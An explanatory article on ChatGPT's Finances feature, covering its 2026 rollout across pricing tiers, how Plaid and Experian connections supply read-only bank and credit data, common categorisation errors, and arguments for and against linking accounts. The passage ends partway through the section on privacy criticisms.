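# ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its access to bank accounts

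## What OpenAI launched and how access widened

Finances, a feature of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, connects to a person's bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. It builds a dashboard of that person's money and uses the account data to answer questions. OpenAI released a preview on 15 May 2026 to US subscribers on Pro, its most expensive personal plan. By October it had opened the feature to free users in the US.

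Budgeting apps such as Monarch, YNAB and Rocket Money already offered linked accounts and spending charts. OpenAI added both to a general chatbot that people also use for work, health questions and private worries. Much of the argument over Finances comes from that combination, and is about whether the advice is good enough to act on and whether the data is safe with OpenAI.

ChatGPT gets account data through Plaid, a US company that passes data from financial institutions to apps a customer has authorised. The Next Web pointed out at the launch that the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and most large budgeting apps also use Plaid. ChatGPT's access is read-only, so it can see account data but cannot move money, trade or change the account. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments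 and liabilities, but not full account numbers. Users can also tell ChatGPT about things that banks don't record, such as a loan from their parents or a plan to buy a car next year. ChatGPT stores these as financial memories and uses them in later conversations about money.

OpenAI showed how connected accounts change ChatGPT's answers by publishing two responses to the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without account data, ChatGPT gave generic advice to pick a concrete target, cancel unused subscriptions and automate a transfer on payday. With Finances connected, it used a sample user's spending between 1 February and 9 May, which included about $1,620 on dining and drinks, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transport. It proposed monthly caps of $450, $300 and $400 on those categories, suggested setting a weekly grocery target and cancelling a few subscriptions,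 and estimated the total saving at about $705 a month.

That answer is far more specific, but its savings figures do not match its own table. The table covers a little over three months of spending, so dining comes to about $500 a month, and a $450 cap would save about $50, not the $150 to $250 given in the answer. The savings given for shopping (about $390 a month in spending) and transport (about $450) have the same problem. Recalculated line by line, the plan saves roughly $240 to $350 a month, at most half of what OpenAI printed. One marketing example is weak evidence about ordinary use, but a reader who saw their own transactions in the table would have had little reason to check the arithmetic.

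### From the Hiro hire to the free tier

A month before the launch, OpenAI bought Hiro Finance, a startup with an AI tool for financial planning. Hiro announced the deal on 13 April 2026 without disclosing the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI financial planning startup Hiro Finance* (2026). Its chatbot asked users about their income, recurring expenses and investments and turned the answers into a financial plan. Hiro called this a "personal AI CFO", or chief financial officer, and claimed to have helped customers manage more than a billion dollars in assets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro, which built a "personal AI CFO"*.

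OpenAI wanted Hiro's staff more than its product. Hiro's founder, Ethan Bloch, moved to OpenAI with the whole staff of about ten, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI acquires Hiro, an AI personal finance startup*. Bloch had earlier sold another company, Digit, to the lender Oportun for more than $200 million. Hiro was to close its app on 20 April and delete all user data by 13 May, two days before OpenAI launched Finances.

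It is hard to tell how much of Finances is Hiro's work. The team's expertise helped shape it, according to Gulf News' *Users can track spending, subscriptions and investments inside ChatGPT*. But Finances launched only 32 days after the deal was announced, which is very little time to build a product that handles bank data. The Hiro team probably either joined a project already well advanced or started work before the deal became public.

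The May preview ran on the web and iOS and supported more than 12,000 financial institutions. OpenAI said it wanted to learn from a smaller group first, then extend the feature to Plus, the next plan down, and eventually to everyone.

Plus subscribers got the feature about six weeks later. OpenAI dates this to 25 June in an update to the launch announcement and to 26 June in its *ChatGPT release notes*. The one-day difference hardly matters, since OpenAI tends to release features in stages and warned in May that some eligible users would have to wait. The same update brought Finances to Android for both Plus and Pro subscribers.

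On 21 September OpenAI added credit scores for Plus and Pro users, through a separate connection to the credit bureau Experian. On 2 October, twenty weeks after the preview, it began opening the feature to US users on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, on the web, iOS and Android. The Mac desktop app followed on 12 November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026). By then OpenAI's rival Anthropic had added a similar feature to its chatbot Claude, as Bonifacic reported in *Now Claude can help with your finances too* (2026).

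### What access cost

OpenAI offered Finances to "Pro users" without distinguishing between its two Pro plans, so the cheapest access was $100 a month. It had introduced the $100 plan on 9 April, five weeks before the launch, and kept the existing $200 plan, which had higher usage limits. Some press reports in May gave the price of Pro as $100 and others as $200, and both were correct. The confusion may have come from OpenAI's website, which did not list the $200 plan when the $100 one appeared (Business Today, 2026).

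The table lists the April prices, which VentureBeat published when the $100 plan came out, and the dates OpenAI opened Finances to each tier.

| Tier | US price per month | Finances from |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 2 October 2026 |
| Go | $8 | 2 October 2026 |
| Plus | $20 | 25 June 2026 |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | 15 May 2026 |

OpenAI stopped selling the $200 plan to new customers sometime after April, then brought it back on 29 September along with a new $500 plan. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the three plans differ in how much subscribers can use the AI models and how fast the models run, not in access to Finances.

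When the feature launched for Pro users in May, conversations with connected accounts ran by default on GPT-5.5 Thinking, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model in ChatGPT (a reasoning model works through a problem before answering). Since October, OpenAI has used GPT-6 Sol for the ordinary chats of Plus and Pro subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for those of Free and Go users. It has not specified in the release notes which model handles Finances questions on each tier, so test results from the launch may not apply to people who joined in October. OpenAI also shows advertisements to Free and Go users, but not to Plus and Pro subscribers.

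### What the 200 million figure counts

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that more than 200 million people come to ChatGPT every month for help with budgeting, investments, future plans "and more". That figure includes people who have not linked an account, so it does not measure the new feature's audience. Quartz (2026) reported on launch day that this many users "already ask financial questions".

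The figure cannot be a count of connected accounts, because OpenAI published it on the day it first let subscribers connect any. OpenAI also did not restrict it to the United States, the only country where Finances works. The list of topics ends in "and more", so it is unclear which questions count. Someone who asks once what an index fund is could well count the same as someone who plans a household budget every week.

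The research firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's app at one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ChatGPT Has One Billion Users* (2026). By that count, about one user in five asks about money in a given month. The ratio is rough because the count of users who ask about money comes from a different source, and Sensor Tower's figure covers only the app.

OpenAI does not give the number of people who have connected an account in its launch announcement, release notes or help page for the feature. For the first six weeks, it can only have been a small fraction of the 200 million people who ask ChatGPT about money, because the feature required a US subscription costing at least $100 a month. After 2 October, Free users could also link a bank, and the number who did would be the best measure of demand. Letting ChatGPT read bank statements is a bigger step than asking it about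 money, and the 200 million figure does not measure how many people would take it.

### The feature in late 2026

By November 2026, Finances was open to US users on all four personal tiers, on the web, iOS and Android and in the Mac app. OpenAI's current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, does not mention subscriptions for businesses or schools. A user can link bank and investment accounts through Plaid, a credit report through Experian, or both.

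The dashboard consists of widgets, small panels that the user can reorder or hide. ChatGPT shows a widget only if it has enough data to fill it, so someone who has linked a single current account will see fewer of them. The full set is:

- **Spend by category:** where the money goes each month.
- **Spend this month:** current spending against recent trends.
- **Upcoming payments:** expected bills and recurring charges.
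- **Subscriptions:** active subscriptions, with amount, frequency and next charge date.
- **Bills:** recurring household and utility payments.
- **Net worth:** how it has changed over time.
- **Portfolio distribution:** the split between shares, bonds, exchange-traded funds, cash and cryptocurrency.
- **Market update:** daily change, current value and size of each shareholding.
- **Credit score:** the score from Experian, the factors behind it and its history.

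IT之家 also described weekly updates, savings goals, stock watchlists, voice conversations and custom finance tools.

Most of the dashboard resembles a typical budgeting app, but Finances differs in letting users ask about their money in a chat. OpenAI suggests questions such as whether the user has made any duplicate payments, how much cash to keep in a current account, and which card does most to raise their credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use). ChatGPT may cite the account data behind an answer. If it has put a transaction in the wrong category, or counted a transfer between two accounts as spending, the user can correct it in the conversation and ask it to remember the correction. Users can also tell it about a house or a private loan that no linked institution reports, and have it saved as a financial memory. ChatGPT can also organise tax information and point to possible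 deductions.

ChatGPT cannot pay a bill, place a trade, change a retirement contribution, open or close an account, or file a tax return. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not an investment adviser and that users are responsible for their own decisions.

These limits apply to Finances; other parts of ChatGPT have different ones. Since 25 August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to let ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, act on some websites where they have signed in. OpenAI promises that the agent will ask for confirmation before making a payment. In November, according to a German report, *ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI launched a payment function that lets ChatGPT buy products once the user approves the purchase biometrically. The statement that ChatGPT "cannot move money" therefore applies only to the Plaid connection.

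OpenAI's own plans for Finances also go beyond reading account data. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said support for Intuit, a US maker of tax and accounting software, was "coming soon". It described a user who gets a credit card recommendation, checks the odds of approval and applies, all inside ChatGPT. In the autumn, the help page still listed only Plaid and Experian as connections, and ChatGPT still could not open a financial account.

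## How ChatGPT gets and uses bank data through Plaid

ChatGPT gets bank data through Plaid, a data aggregator that links to many institutions so that each app doesn't have to. Plaid collects the data from the bank and passes it to OpenAI, which keeps a copy (the synced data). ChatGPT answers questions from that copy and does not log in to anyone's bank.

### From the first click to the access token

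A user starts by selecting "Get started" on the Finances page, or by typing "@Finances, connect my accounts" in any conversation, and then chooses "Connect with Plaid". This opens Link, a window that Plaid supplies to the apps it serves. Nearly every app that uses Plaid has to use Link, so OpenAI's connection presumably follows the sequence in Plaid's *Link overview*:

1. OpenAI asks Plaid for a link token, a temporary code, and uses it to open Link inside ChatGPT.
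2. The user picks a bank. Link lists the types of data that the app wants.
3. At most large banks, Link sends the user to the bank's own website or app to sign in and approve the sharing. The user chooses which accounts to share, either there or back in Link.
4. Plaid gives OpenAI a second temporary code, the public token.
5. OpenAI exchanges the public token for a permanent access token, stores it, and includes it in every later request to Plaid for data.

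An access token covers one login at one institution, according to Plaid's *Token endpoints*. Someone with a current account at one bank and a credit card at another has to sign in twice, and OpenAI then holds two tokens. OpenAI can use a token to ask Plaid for data, but not to sign in to the bank.

Plaid calls the access token permanent, but the customer's consent often expires. Plaid's *OAuth guide* lists American Express, Capital One, Citibank, Fidelity and PNC among the institutions that make customers renew consent every 12 months. USAA allows 18 months, and Chase is not on the list. Many banks also let customers withdraw consent on the bank's website, which breaks the connection after a day or two. Chase customers must use Chase's site to remove an individual account from the connection. If they delete the connection and make a new one, their old choices carry over.

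Withdrawing consent at the bank only stops the app from receiving new data. Plaid's *Consent API* explains that a customer must ask the app to delete the data it already has. For Finances, that means also disconnecting the account in ChatGPT.

### What happens to the bank password

Many banks now run an official interface that lets other companies fetch customer data. Most of the large ones combine it with OAuth, a standard that lets customers approve access while giving their password only to the bank. Where a bank has no such interface, Plaid uses an older method in which it stores the customer's username and password and logs in with them to collect the data. Plaid also describes a third method, in which the customer types the password into Plaid's window but Plaid does not keep it.

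| Type of connection | Where the customer types the password | Does Plaid store it? | Does OpenAI get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official interface with OAuth | Bank's website or app | No | No |
| Official interface without OAuth | Plaid's window | No | No |
| Login-based collection | Plaid's window | Yes | No |

When Plaid connects through a bank's official interface, the bank gives it a security identifier, which Plaid uses to reconnect at regular intervals. Plaid tells banks that build an OAuth connection to require a second factor, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint, on top of the password.

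Most customers of big US banks will never type their password into Plaid's window, because their banks use OAuth, which opens the bank's own site or app so that only the bank sees the password. Chase, Citi, Wells Fargo, Bank of America and the credit union Navy Federal use OAuth, according to a list that Plaid edited in June 2026. Customers of smaller banks and credit unions are more likely to encounter the older method, in which they type their password into Plaid's window. Plaid may or may not keep that password, and the user probably can't tell which from the screen. While a bank is moving to OAuth, two of its customers can have different types of connection.

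A token gives only the access the customer approved, and the bank can cancel it without changing the customer's password. A stored password gives access to everything the customer can reach online, unless the bank asks for a second factor. Storing a password is also less convenient, since OpenAI advises users who have changed their bank username to remove the connection and make a new one.

### What ChatGPT receives

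OpenAI names four kinds of data that ChatGPT can see. Plaid's *Data Transparency Messaging Guide*, written for developers, gives a fuller idea of what each may contain:

- Balances, with the name and type of each account and a masked account number.
- Transactions, with amounts, dates, descriptions, locations and spending categories.
- Investments, with the securities held, their quantities and prices, and past trades.
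- Liabilities, meaning credit cards and loans, with credit limits, interest rates, payment due dates and repayment status.

Not every bank supplies all of this. Some share balances but not the full transaction history, or a loan's balance but not its interest rate.

The user may also agree to share more than the four kinds of data. Plaid's products for transactions, investments and liabilities all require consent to share "contact info", which can include the account owner's name, email, phone number and address. OpenAI does not list contact details among the things ChatGPT can see, and it may never request them, but Plaid's consent screen could surprise someone who has read only OpenAI's list.

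### What enforces read-only access

ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers, make payments or trades, or change accounts. Plaid's documentation suggests that these limits come mostly from the permissions ChatGPT has, rather than from OpenAI designing it to leave wider access unused.

To take money from a US bank account, a company normally needs the account number and the routing number, which identifies the bank. Plaid treats these two numbers as a separate type of data with its own line on the consent screen. Plaid's Auth product, which supplies the numbers, and its Transfer product, which moves money, require the user's consent to share them. The products for balances, transactions, investments and liabilities do not. If an app requests data that the user has not agreed to share, Plaid returns an error, and the app has to send the user back through Link to ask for the additional consent.

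Banks that use OAuth can add their own check by letting customers choose which accounts and types of data to share. A customer may share a current account but not a credit card, or contact details but not transactions, and Plaid returns an error if an app requests anything the customer left out. The consent records that Plaid keeps for banks also separate data by type, with payment numbers in one group and balances, transactions and investments in others. All of these groups cover reading data, and none gives permission to place a trade or change a setting. So ChatGPT could not pay a bill with the access OpenAI describes, even if it misunderstood a request or someone tricked it.

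OpenAI chooses which permissions to request but has not published its Plaid settings. Plaid's *Troubleshooting Transactions* explains that an app loses access to credit cards if it makes Auth or Transfer a required part of the connection, because those products don't support them. Finances links credit cards, so OpenAI probably doesn't require either product, though it could still request one as an optional extra. A user can check whether it does by looking for "account and routing number" on Plaid's consent screen. Plaid has applied this consent system automatically to new US customers since 31 October 2024 but was still moving some older ones onto it, so it very likely covers Finances, which launched in 2026.

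The read-only limit is weaker for login-based connections because the bank has not issued a limited permission, and Plaid holds a password that could allow more than reading data. Only Plaid's own systems keep the access read-only. OpenAI still gets only what Plaid passes on.

### From the first sync to an answer

Once OpenAI has the access token, it can request the transaction history. According to Plaid's *Introduction to Transactions*, an app gets 90 days of history by default and can request up to 730 days, about two years. The most recent 30 days can arrive before the rest. OpenAI tells users that syncing and categorising usually take a few minutes and occasionally several hours, so if a user asks a question straight after connecting, ChatGPT may answer it using only part of the data.

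OpenAI has not said how many days of transaction history it requests. The best hint is in TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, published on 1 July. The reviewer asked how much they had spent eating out that year and got a breakdown by restaurant. Nobody could have linked an account before 15 May, so a 90-day history would have missed at least all of January. The review mentions no gap, which suggests that OpenAI requests more than the default 90 days. This is weak evidence, though, because a total that left out a month would look just as plausible.

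After the first sync, Plaid typically checks each bank for new transactions between one and four times a day and notifies the app when it finds any. The app then fetches only the transactions that were added, modified or removed. A purchase made in the morning may not appear until that night or the next day. If the bank's systems are down, Finances may keep showing data from the last successful sync, and the page displays the time of that sync.

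Plaid also sorts the transactions, giving each a broad category, a narrower one and a confidence rating. Plaid's *Personal Finance Category migration guide* gives the example of a purchase with the broad category "general merchandise", the narrower category "electronics" and a confidence rating of "very high". Plaid released a more accurate version of the system in December 2025. About 95% of transactions typically come with a category, though that figure doesn't measure how often the category is right. OpenAI says ChatGPT also categorises the data, but doesn't say how much it relies on Plaid's labels.

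ChatGPT builds the dashboard from the sorted transactions and other account data, and may add a short summary and some suggested questions. Users can then ask about the data on the Finances page or in an ordinary chat. The TechRadar reviewer asked what had changed in their spending that month, and ChatGPT asked about a few large purchases at places where the reviewer had not shopped before. The reviewer explained that they were gifts, which the bank data could not show. ChatGPT then concluded that everyday spending had stayed about the same and that the gifts accounted for much of the rise.

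### Financial memories and temporary chats

Financial memories let users save such explanations. They are a separate type of memory that ChatGPT uses in financial conversations anywhere in the app, not just on the Finances page. One of OpenAI's examples is "My rent is split with my partner." If the user pays the landlord $2,000 a month and the partner sends back $1,000, the bank data includes both payments but nothing that connects them. With the memory, ChatGPT can work out that housing costs the user $1,000 a month.

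Users can also set rules, such as a minimum balance to keep in their current account, and can view or delete memories on the Finances page. Memories can go out of date. If someone tells ChatGPT about a loan from their parents and then pays half of it back, no lender reports the new balance, so ChatGPT may keep using the old one in its plans until the user corrects the memory.

In a temporary chat, ChatGPT does not access linked accounts, use memories or create new ones, and the chat does not appear in the user's history. The accounts stay connected, but ChatGPT can't use them to answer a question such as how much the user spent last month. A temporary chat suits general questions, such as how a type of pension works, and questions the user would rather keep separate from their own finances.

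### The separate Experian connection

To link a credit report, the user fills in a form from Experian, one of the three big US credit bureaus, to prove their identity and authorise access. OpenAI warns users to enter personal details and verification codes in Experian's form, not in the chat. Experian then sends OpenAI the credit report, the score and alerts about important changes, such as a new account or address. The check is a soft inquiry, which does not affect the score.

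The score is VantageScore 3.0, which the three credit bureaus developed together and which runs from 300 to 850. Only some lenders use it. A mortgage lender may look at a different score, or at a report from another bureau, and offer a worse rate than the user would expect from the score in ChatGPT.

Experian updates the score and report monthly, so they can differ from the bank data. If a user pays off a card, the payment may appear in the linked current account within a day, but the credit report shows the old balance until the card company reports the new one and the next monthly update arrives. If the user asks before then which card is hurting their score most, ChatGPT could name the one they have already paid off. ChatGPT can explain the report but cannot dispute an error in it or freeze the user's credit.

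### Why the figures go wrong

Some errors come from missing data. Capital One supplies only 90 days of transactions, even if the app requests more. If a user links a Capital One account in April, a car insurance premium paid in early January will be missing, and a budget based on that history will set aside too little. Capital One also does not let customers link credit cards with overdue payments. If a customer with an overdue card asks ChatGPT for a plan to pay off debt and doesn't mention that card, the plan could leave out their most urgent debt.

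Other errors come from the way banks record card purchases. A purchase usually starts as pending and becomes final, or "posted", one to five business days later. Plaid's *Transaction states* explains that the posted transaction is a new record, not an update of the old one, and that the name and amount can change. A restaurant bill might be $40 while pending and $48 once it includes the tip. Plaid tells the app to remove the first record and add the second. If the app adds the second but fails to remove the first, the $48 meal appears as $88 of spending.

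Matching a pending transaction to its posted version is difficult because banks often don't link the two, according to Plaid's *Finding the right fit*. Hotels and petrol stations also place temporary holds on cards, which can appear as pending transactions and then vanish. Duplicates also arise when a user links the same account twice. If ChatGPT reports a duplicate payment, the user may therefore have been charged only once, so it is worth checking the bank's own statement before complaining to a shop.

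The largest errors probably come from transfers, because a single transfer can be as large as a month's spending. For example, someone might put all of a month's spending, $1,200, on a credit card and then pay the bill in full from a current account. With both accounts linked, the data contains $1,200 of purchases on the card, a $1,200 payment out of the current account and a $1,200 payment into the card account. Only the purchases are spending, so counting the payment out of the current account as well would double the total to $2,400. The budgeting app Monarch treats card payments as transfers for this reason and leaves them out of its spending totals.

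If ChatGPT counts the payment out of the current account as spending too, the month's total comes to $2,400. The payment into the card account can cause a second error. NerdWallet's finance app, for example, sometimes miscategorizes card payments and counts them as income unless the user corrects the category. The table shows the result of each mistake.

| | Correct | Payment counted as spending | Payment counted as spending and as income |
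|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Spending | $1,200 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Left over | $1,800 | $600 | $1,800 |

If only the first mistake occurs, a user who asks how much they can afford to save each month gets an answer that is $1,200 too low. If both occur, income and spending are each $1,200 too high, but the amount left over is right, which makes the error harder to notice. The user can check the categories against their net worth. The purchases reduce it by $1,200, but paying the bill doesn't change it, because cash and debt fall by the same amount. If net worth rises by $1,800 in a month when the user apparently had only $600 left over, and investments haven't moved much, something is wrong with the categories.

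Whether a card payment should count as spending depends on which accounts ChatGPT can see. If the user has linked the current account but not the card, the $1,200 payment is the only record of the month's purchases, and leaving it out reduces spending to zero. OpenAI acknowledges that transfers, card payments, reimbursements and pending duplicates can all distort a spending breakdown, and it suggests asking ChatGPT which transactions it included. For anyone who pays by credit card, the card payment is the first thing to look for in that list.

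## The case for connecting accounts to ChatGPT

Supporters of Finances argue that it brings financial help to people who can't afford an adviser, that ChatGPT gives better answers when it can see their accounts, and that it has no more access than budgeting apps have had for years. The people who make this case most strongly work for OpenAI and Plaid, which both gain from every new connection, so their claims are worth checking against figures from other sources.

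### Help for people without an adviser

Ethan Bloch, the Hiro founder who joined OpenAI in April, says that good financial help has been a privilege of the wealthy. His earlier company, Digit, ran an app that automatically moved small sums into savings, but it had to charge the people it wanted to help. According to Tearsheet's *OpenAI and Plaid take another shot at personal finance*, money-management apps in general never found a sustainable business model. OpenAI is better placed because it can spread the cost over a chatbot that many people already pay for.

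Zach Perret, Plaid's chief executive, made a similar argument on launch day, calling the feature "an important step towards bringing sophisticated, personalized financial advice to more people", according to American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*. In a Bloomberg story carried by BenefitsPRO (2026), he described the goal as "greater financial freedom", by which he meant a better understanding of financial products and more trust in the financial system.

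Bloch is largely right about who gets advice. When Gallup surveyed 2,036 US adults in April 2025, 54% of those with upper incomes used a financial adviser or planner, against 39% of middle earners and 20% of lower earners. The overall figure of 41% is probably high, because Gallup asked whether people used advisers as a source of information or advice at all. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a later Gallup survey in which three-quarters of adults had sought guidance in the past year, and 32% of those had used an adviser. That is about one adult in four. YouGov found that even among people who own investments, only 32% use an adviser in 2026.

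Fees explain part of this. NerdWallet's *What Will a Financial Advisor Cost You?* gives averages from a 2026 study by Envestnet, a wealth management technology company: $307 an hour, $2,926 for a one-off plan, $6,815 for a year's retainer, or 0.96% a year of the money the adviser manages. The average retainer has risen 52% since 2023, according to Money (2026). The percentage fee has fallen slightly, but advisers who charge it typically want clients with at least $100,000 or $250,000, because a client with $5,000 would bring in only $48 a year.

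Some advisers help people with less money. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 certified financial planners, reported by Money (2026), about 53% had income or asset requirements, but two-thirds did some free work for underserved clients. Some people also choose not to hire an adviser. The insurer Primerica polled adults earning between $30,000 and $130,000. Among those without an adviser, nearly a quarter thought they had too little money to need one, and another 35% thought it would cost too much.

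A year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, less than one hour with the average adviser. But the access argument was weak when Bloch and Perret first made it, because Finances cost at least $1,200 a year in May. Dylan Lerner, a digital banking analyst at Javelin Strategy, told American Banker at the time that starting with the most expensive tier "directly ties monetization to capability". The argument became much stronger on 2 October, when OpenAI opened the feature to free users.

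The case still depends on ChatGPT's advice being good enough to replace some of what an adviser does, and on advice making people better off. The second is less certain than the industry suggests. The TIAA Institute, whose parent company sells financial advice, found that people with an adviser had an average net worth of $800,000, compared with $388,000 for those without. The gap remained after the institute controlled for income and other demographic factors. But people who hire an adviser may well have been keener savers already, and no survey of this kind can fully rule that out.

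A randomised trial avoids that problem because chance decides who gets the help. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching*, Skimmyhorn and Turner (2025) tested a yearlong programme of education, advice and encouragement, and tracked participants through credit bureau records. Coaching did not meaningfully improve their credit scores or reduce their debt with collection agencies. The records stopped a year after people applied, so the trial would have missed slower gains, and a human coach differs from a chatbot that can see every transaction. Even so, I take the result as a reason to doubt that access to help is enough by itself.

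### Answers from a person's own accounts

People already ask ChatGPT about money, so supporters need only show that it answers better with access to their accounts, not that a chatbot is the best place to ask. Lerner argues that connecting accounts saves users effort. Without account data, a chatbot has to ask about "every dollar of the consumer's financial life" before it can give tailored advice. With Finances, Lerner said, "that friction has largely disappeared".

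Linking a bank account saves more effort for some questions than for others. Bloomberg's example was asking which credit card to pay off first. Paying off $1,000 saves about $270 a year on a card that charges 27% interest and $180 on one that charges 18%, so the 27% card should come first. ChatGPT can work that out from four typed numbers, so linking an account saves perhaps a minute. But a question about a year of restaurant spending could involve hundreds of transactions, too many to type in by hand. Linking an account also helps with problems people don't know they have, such as a forgotten subscription.

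In *The Value of Holistic Financial Advice*, the behavioural economist Shlomo Benartzi argues that advice should cover savings, debt and insurance together, and that an app with data on only one of them will mislead customers. For instance, a savings app with no data on a customer's debts may recommend saving when the customer should be paying off a card. ChatGPT with every account linked comes closer to Benartzi's proposal than an ordinary banking app does.

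Benartzi puts the value of such advice at $4,384 a year, or 7.5% of income, for what the paper calls the typical household. That figure adds up the gains from correcting three mistakes, taken from separate studies of different groups of people, so only someone who makes all three would gain the full amount. Averaged over all workers, including those who make none of them, the gain is about 2.5% of pay. The table breaks the total down by mistake and lists what ChatGPT would need to know to catch each one.

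| Mistake | Yearly cost to someone who makes it | Average gain across all workers | What ChatGPT would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing part of an employer's retirement match | $1,242 | 0.51% of pay | The employer's matching rules |
| Not refinancing a mortgage when rates fall | $2,632 | 0.78% of pay | The loan's interest rate and current offers |
| Choosing the wrong health plan | $510 | 1.22% of pay | The price and terms of each plan |

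Nearly half of the average gain comes from health insurance, where bank data is of little use. Employers usually deduct premiums before wages reach the bank, and they provide the plan terms in documents that a user could give to ChatGPT without linking an account. Finances could help more with mortgages, because Plaid can supply the interest rate if the lender shares it. But refinancing saves money only when rates have fallen, and Benartzi notes that they had recently risen.

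Finances is best suited to helping with credit cards, which Benartzi leaves out of the total. Benartzi cites research finding that households with five or more cards lose an average of $1,571 a year by not paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first. The connection is meant to provide the balances and interest rates needed to plan those payments.

So the context argument is sound for questions that transactions and debts can answer, provided the data is complete and ChatGPT sorts it correctly. Plaid is working to improve the sorting. Its chief technology officer, Robinson (2026), writes in *What ChatGPT’s new experience signals for digital finance* that a new model classifies income 48% more accurately, but doesn't give the original accuracy. Better sorting won't supply missing data such as home equity, which users have to add themselves.

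### What users say they have gained

TechRadar's *ChatGPT Plus costs me $20 a month* gives the most detailed account of savings, from a journalist who used Finances for two months. ChatGPT's weekly report picked out an unused music app at $9.99 and a streaming add-on at $11.99 a month, which the journalist had bought to watch one series and then forgotten. When the internet bill rose by $10, ChatGPT wrote talking points for a call to the provider, and the provider restored the discount. The journalist also saved about $35 a month by collecting more takeaway meals instead of having them delivered.

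The savings come to about $67 a month, or $47 after paying for Plus. Roughly $32 of the $67 should recur without further effort, and the rest depends on keeping up the new habit. This is one person's experience, and a budgeting app could have found the same two subscriptions, but it is better evidence than most because the reviewer itemised the savings and had no stake in the product. The reviewer also would not turn to ChatGPT first for a big financial decision.

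Convenience may matter as much as the savings. In an earlier test, the same reviewer thought Finances could help people who avoid looking at their money because spreadsheets make them uncomfortable. Users of most budgeting apps have to learn a system first, but the reviewer could phrase questions to ChatGPT however they liked. If that attracts people who would never have opened a budgeting app, comparing ChatGPT with those apps understates its value. I know of no data on how many such people there are.

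In a testimonial OpenAI published with the launch, Richard K. Sohn, a psychologist who tested the feature as a Pro subscriber, said it helped him find "a realistic monthly plan" for paying off a mortgage. The testimonial is more advertising than evidence, because OpenAI chose it and it includes no figures.

Plaid's numbers also have limits. According to Robinson, 64% of consumers who have used AI for their finances say it made them better at evaluating financial products, and 53% say it helped them manage daily spending. Robinson published these figures the day Finances launched, so they describe other uses of AI. They also exclude people who had never used AI for their finances, and users who feel better at evaluating products may not choose better ones.

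### The same access as a budgeting app

The third argument is for people who are alarmed by the idea of linking a bank account to ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg, most US consumers have already linked one to a finance app through Plaid. A Plaid representative told American Banker that the ChatGPT connection works the same way as those of Plaid's other customers, which include most large budgeting apps. On this view, someone who has trusted Monarch with their transactions for five years has already taken the step that worries them, and ChatGPT can't move their money.

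The read-only limit can persuade hesitant users. The TechRadar reviewer hesitated before connecting, then agreed because the feature could view spending but not carry out transactions.

The argument is right about what passes through the connection but weaker about what happens afterwards, because people tell ChatGPT about much more than money. Lerner accepted that a normal Plaid connection "may not necessarily create new security risks for financial institutions", but asked what data the model would see and keep. This can vary between products with similar access. Chen (2026), in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*, found that ChatGPT's feature and Anthropic's rival feature for Claude both read users' bank accounts but differ in their privacy settings.

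The argument also assumes that access will stay read-only. OpenAI's product lead Ty Geri confirmed that limit in May, and Bloomberg reported it as the position "at the moment". Perret expected the product to look different within one to three years. The payment function that OpenAI launched in November is separate from the Plaid connection, but users who connected an account because ChatGPT could only read their data now have to keep track of which parts of ChatGPT are still read-only.

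### What a dashboard can do for people with little money

One objection to Bloch's argument is that people with the least money may have the least to gain. Someone with no investments doesn't need a portfolio chart, and someone who already watches every dollar probably has no forgotten streaming add-on to cancel. Many people who miss bills know where their money goes but don't have enough of it. In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025*, 16% of adults had not paid all their bills in the previous month.

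Supporters reasonably argue that people under financial stress are already looking for help and mostly not getting it from professionals. In the later Gallup survey, 14% of financially stressed people who sought guidance had used an adviser, 21% had used AI, and 43% had asked family. Gallup's measure of stress depends on whether people's finances support the life they want, so this group is not limited to the poor. For these people, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT is a relative or a web search, which is much easier to improve on than a certified planner.

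Small mistakes also cost poorer people more of their income. In the research Benartzi cites, nearly 70% of workers earning under $35,000 chose the wrong health plan, compared with about 30% of those earning over $100,000. As a share of pay, the lowest earners stood to gain five to ten times as much from a better choice. About a quarter of households eligible for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low earners, don't claim it and miss out on an average of $1,681, far more than anyone is likely to save by cancelling subscriptions.

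I think this answers the objection for financial help in general, but only partly for a dashboard. ChatGPT can explain the tax credit to someone who hasn't linked any accounts. For a person with very little money, bank data mostly helps with timing. For example, a warning that a $90 bill will go out on Friday and wages won't arrive until Monday could save them an overdraft fee. But Plaid may update an account only once a day, and a day-old balance is a much bigger problem for someone with $60 left than for someone with $6,000.

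The larger gains come from completing tasks for people. Benartzi describes a study in which researchers used families' tax records to fill in their college aid forms, and college enrolment among low- and moderate-income students rose by about 25%. Finances is read-only, which makes it easier to trust but prevents it from filing tax returns or submitting applications, the kind of help that would probably benefit the poorest users most.

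## The case against connecting accounts to ChatGPT

Critics of Finances mainly argue that transactions reveal too much about a person's life, that a chatbot gets people to disclose even more, and that ChatGPT gives advice without an adviser's liability. Financial advisers, who compete with ChatGPT, mostly make the last argument. Some critics would be happier with a chatbot that offered better terms, while others object to linking a bank account to any current chatbot.

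### What transactions reveal

Ridhi Shetty, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, said in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks* that users' financial data can reveal "deeply personal details", including their habits, relationships and vulnerabilities. OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT can't see full account numbers does little to address her concern, which is about the rest of the data.

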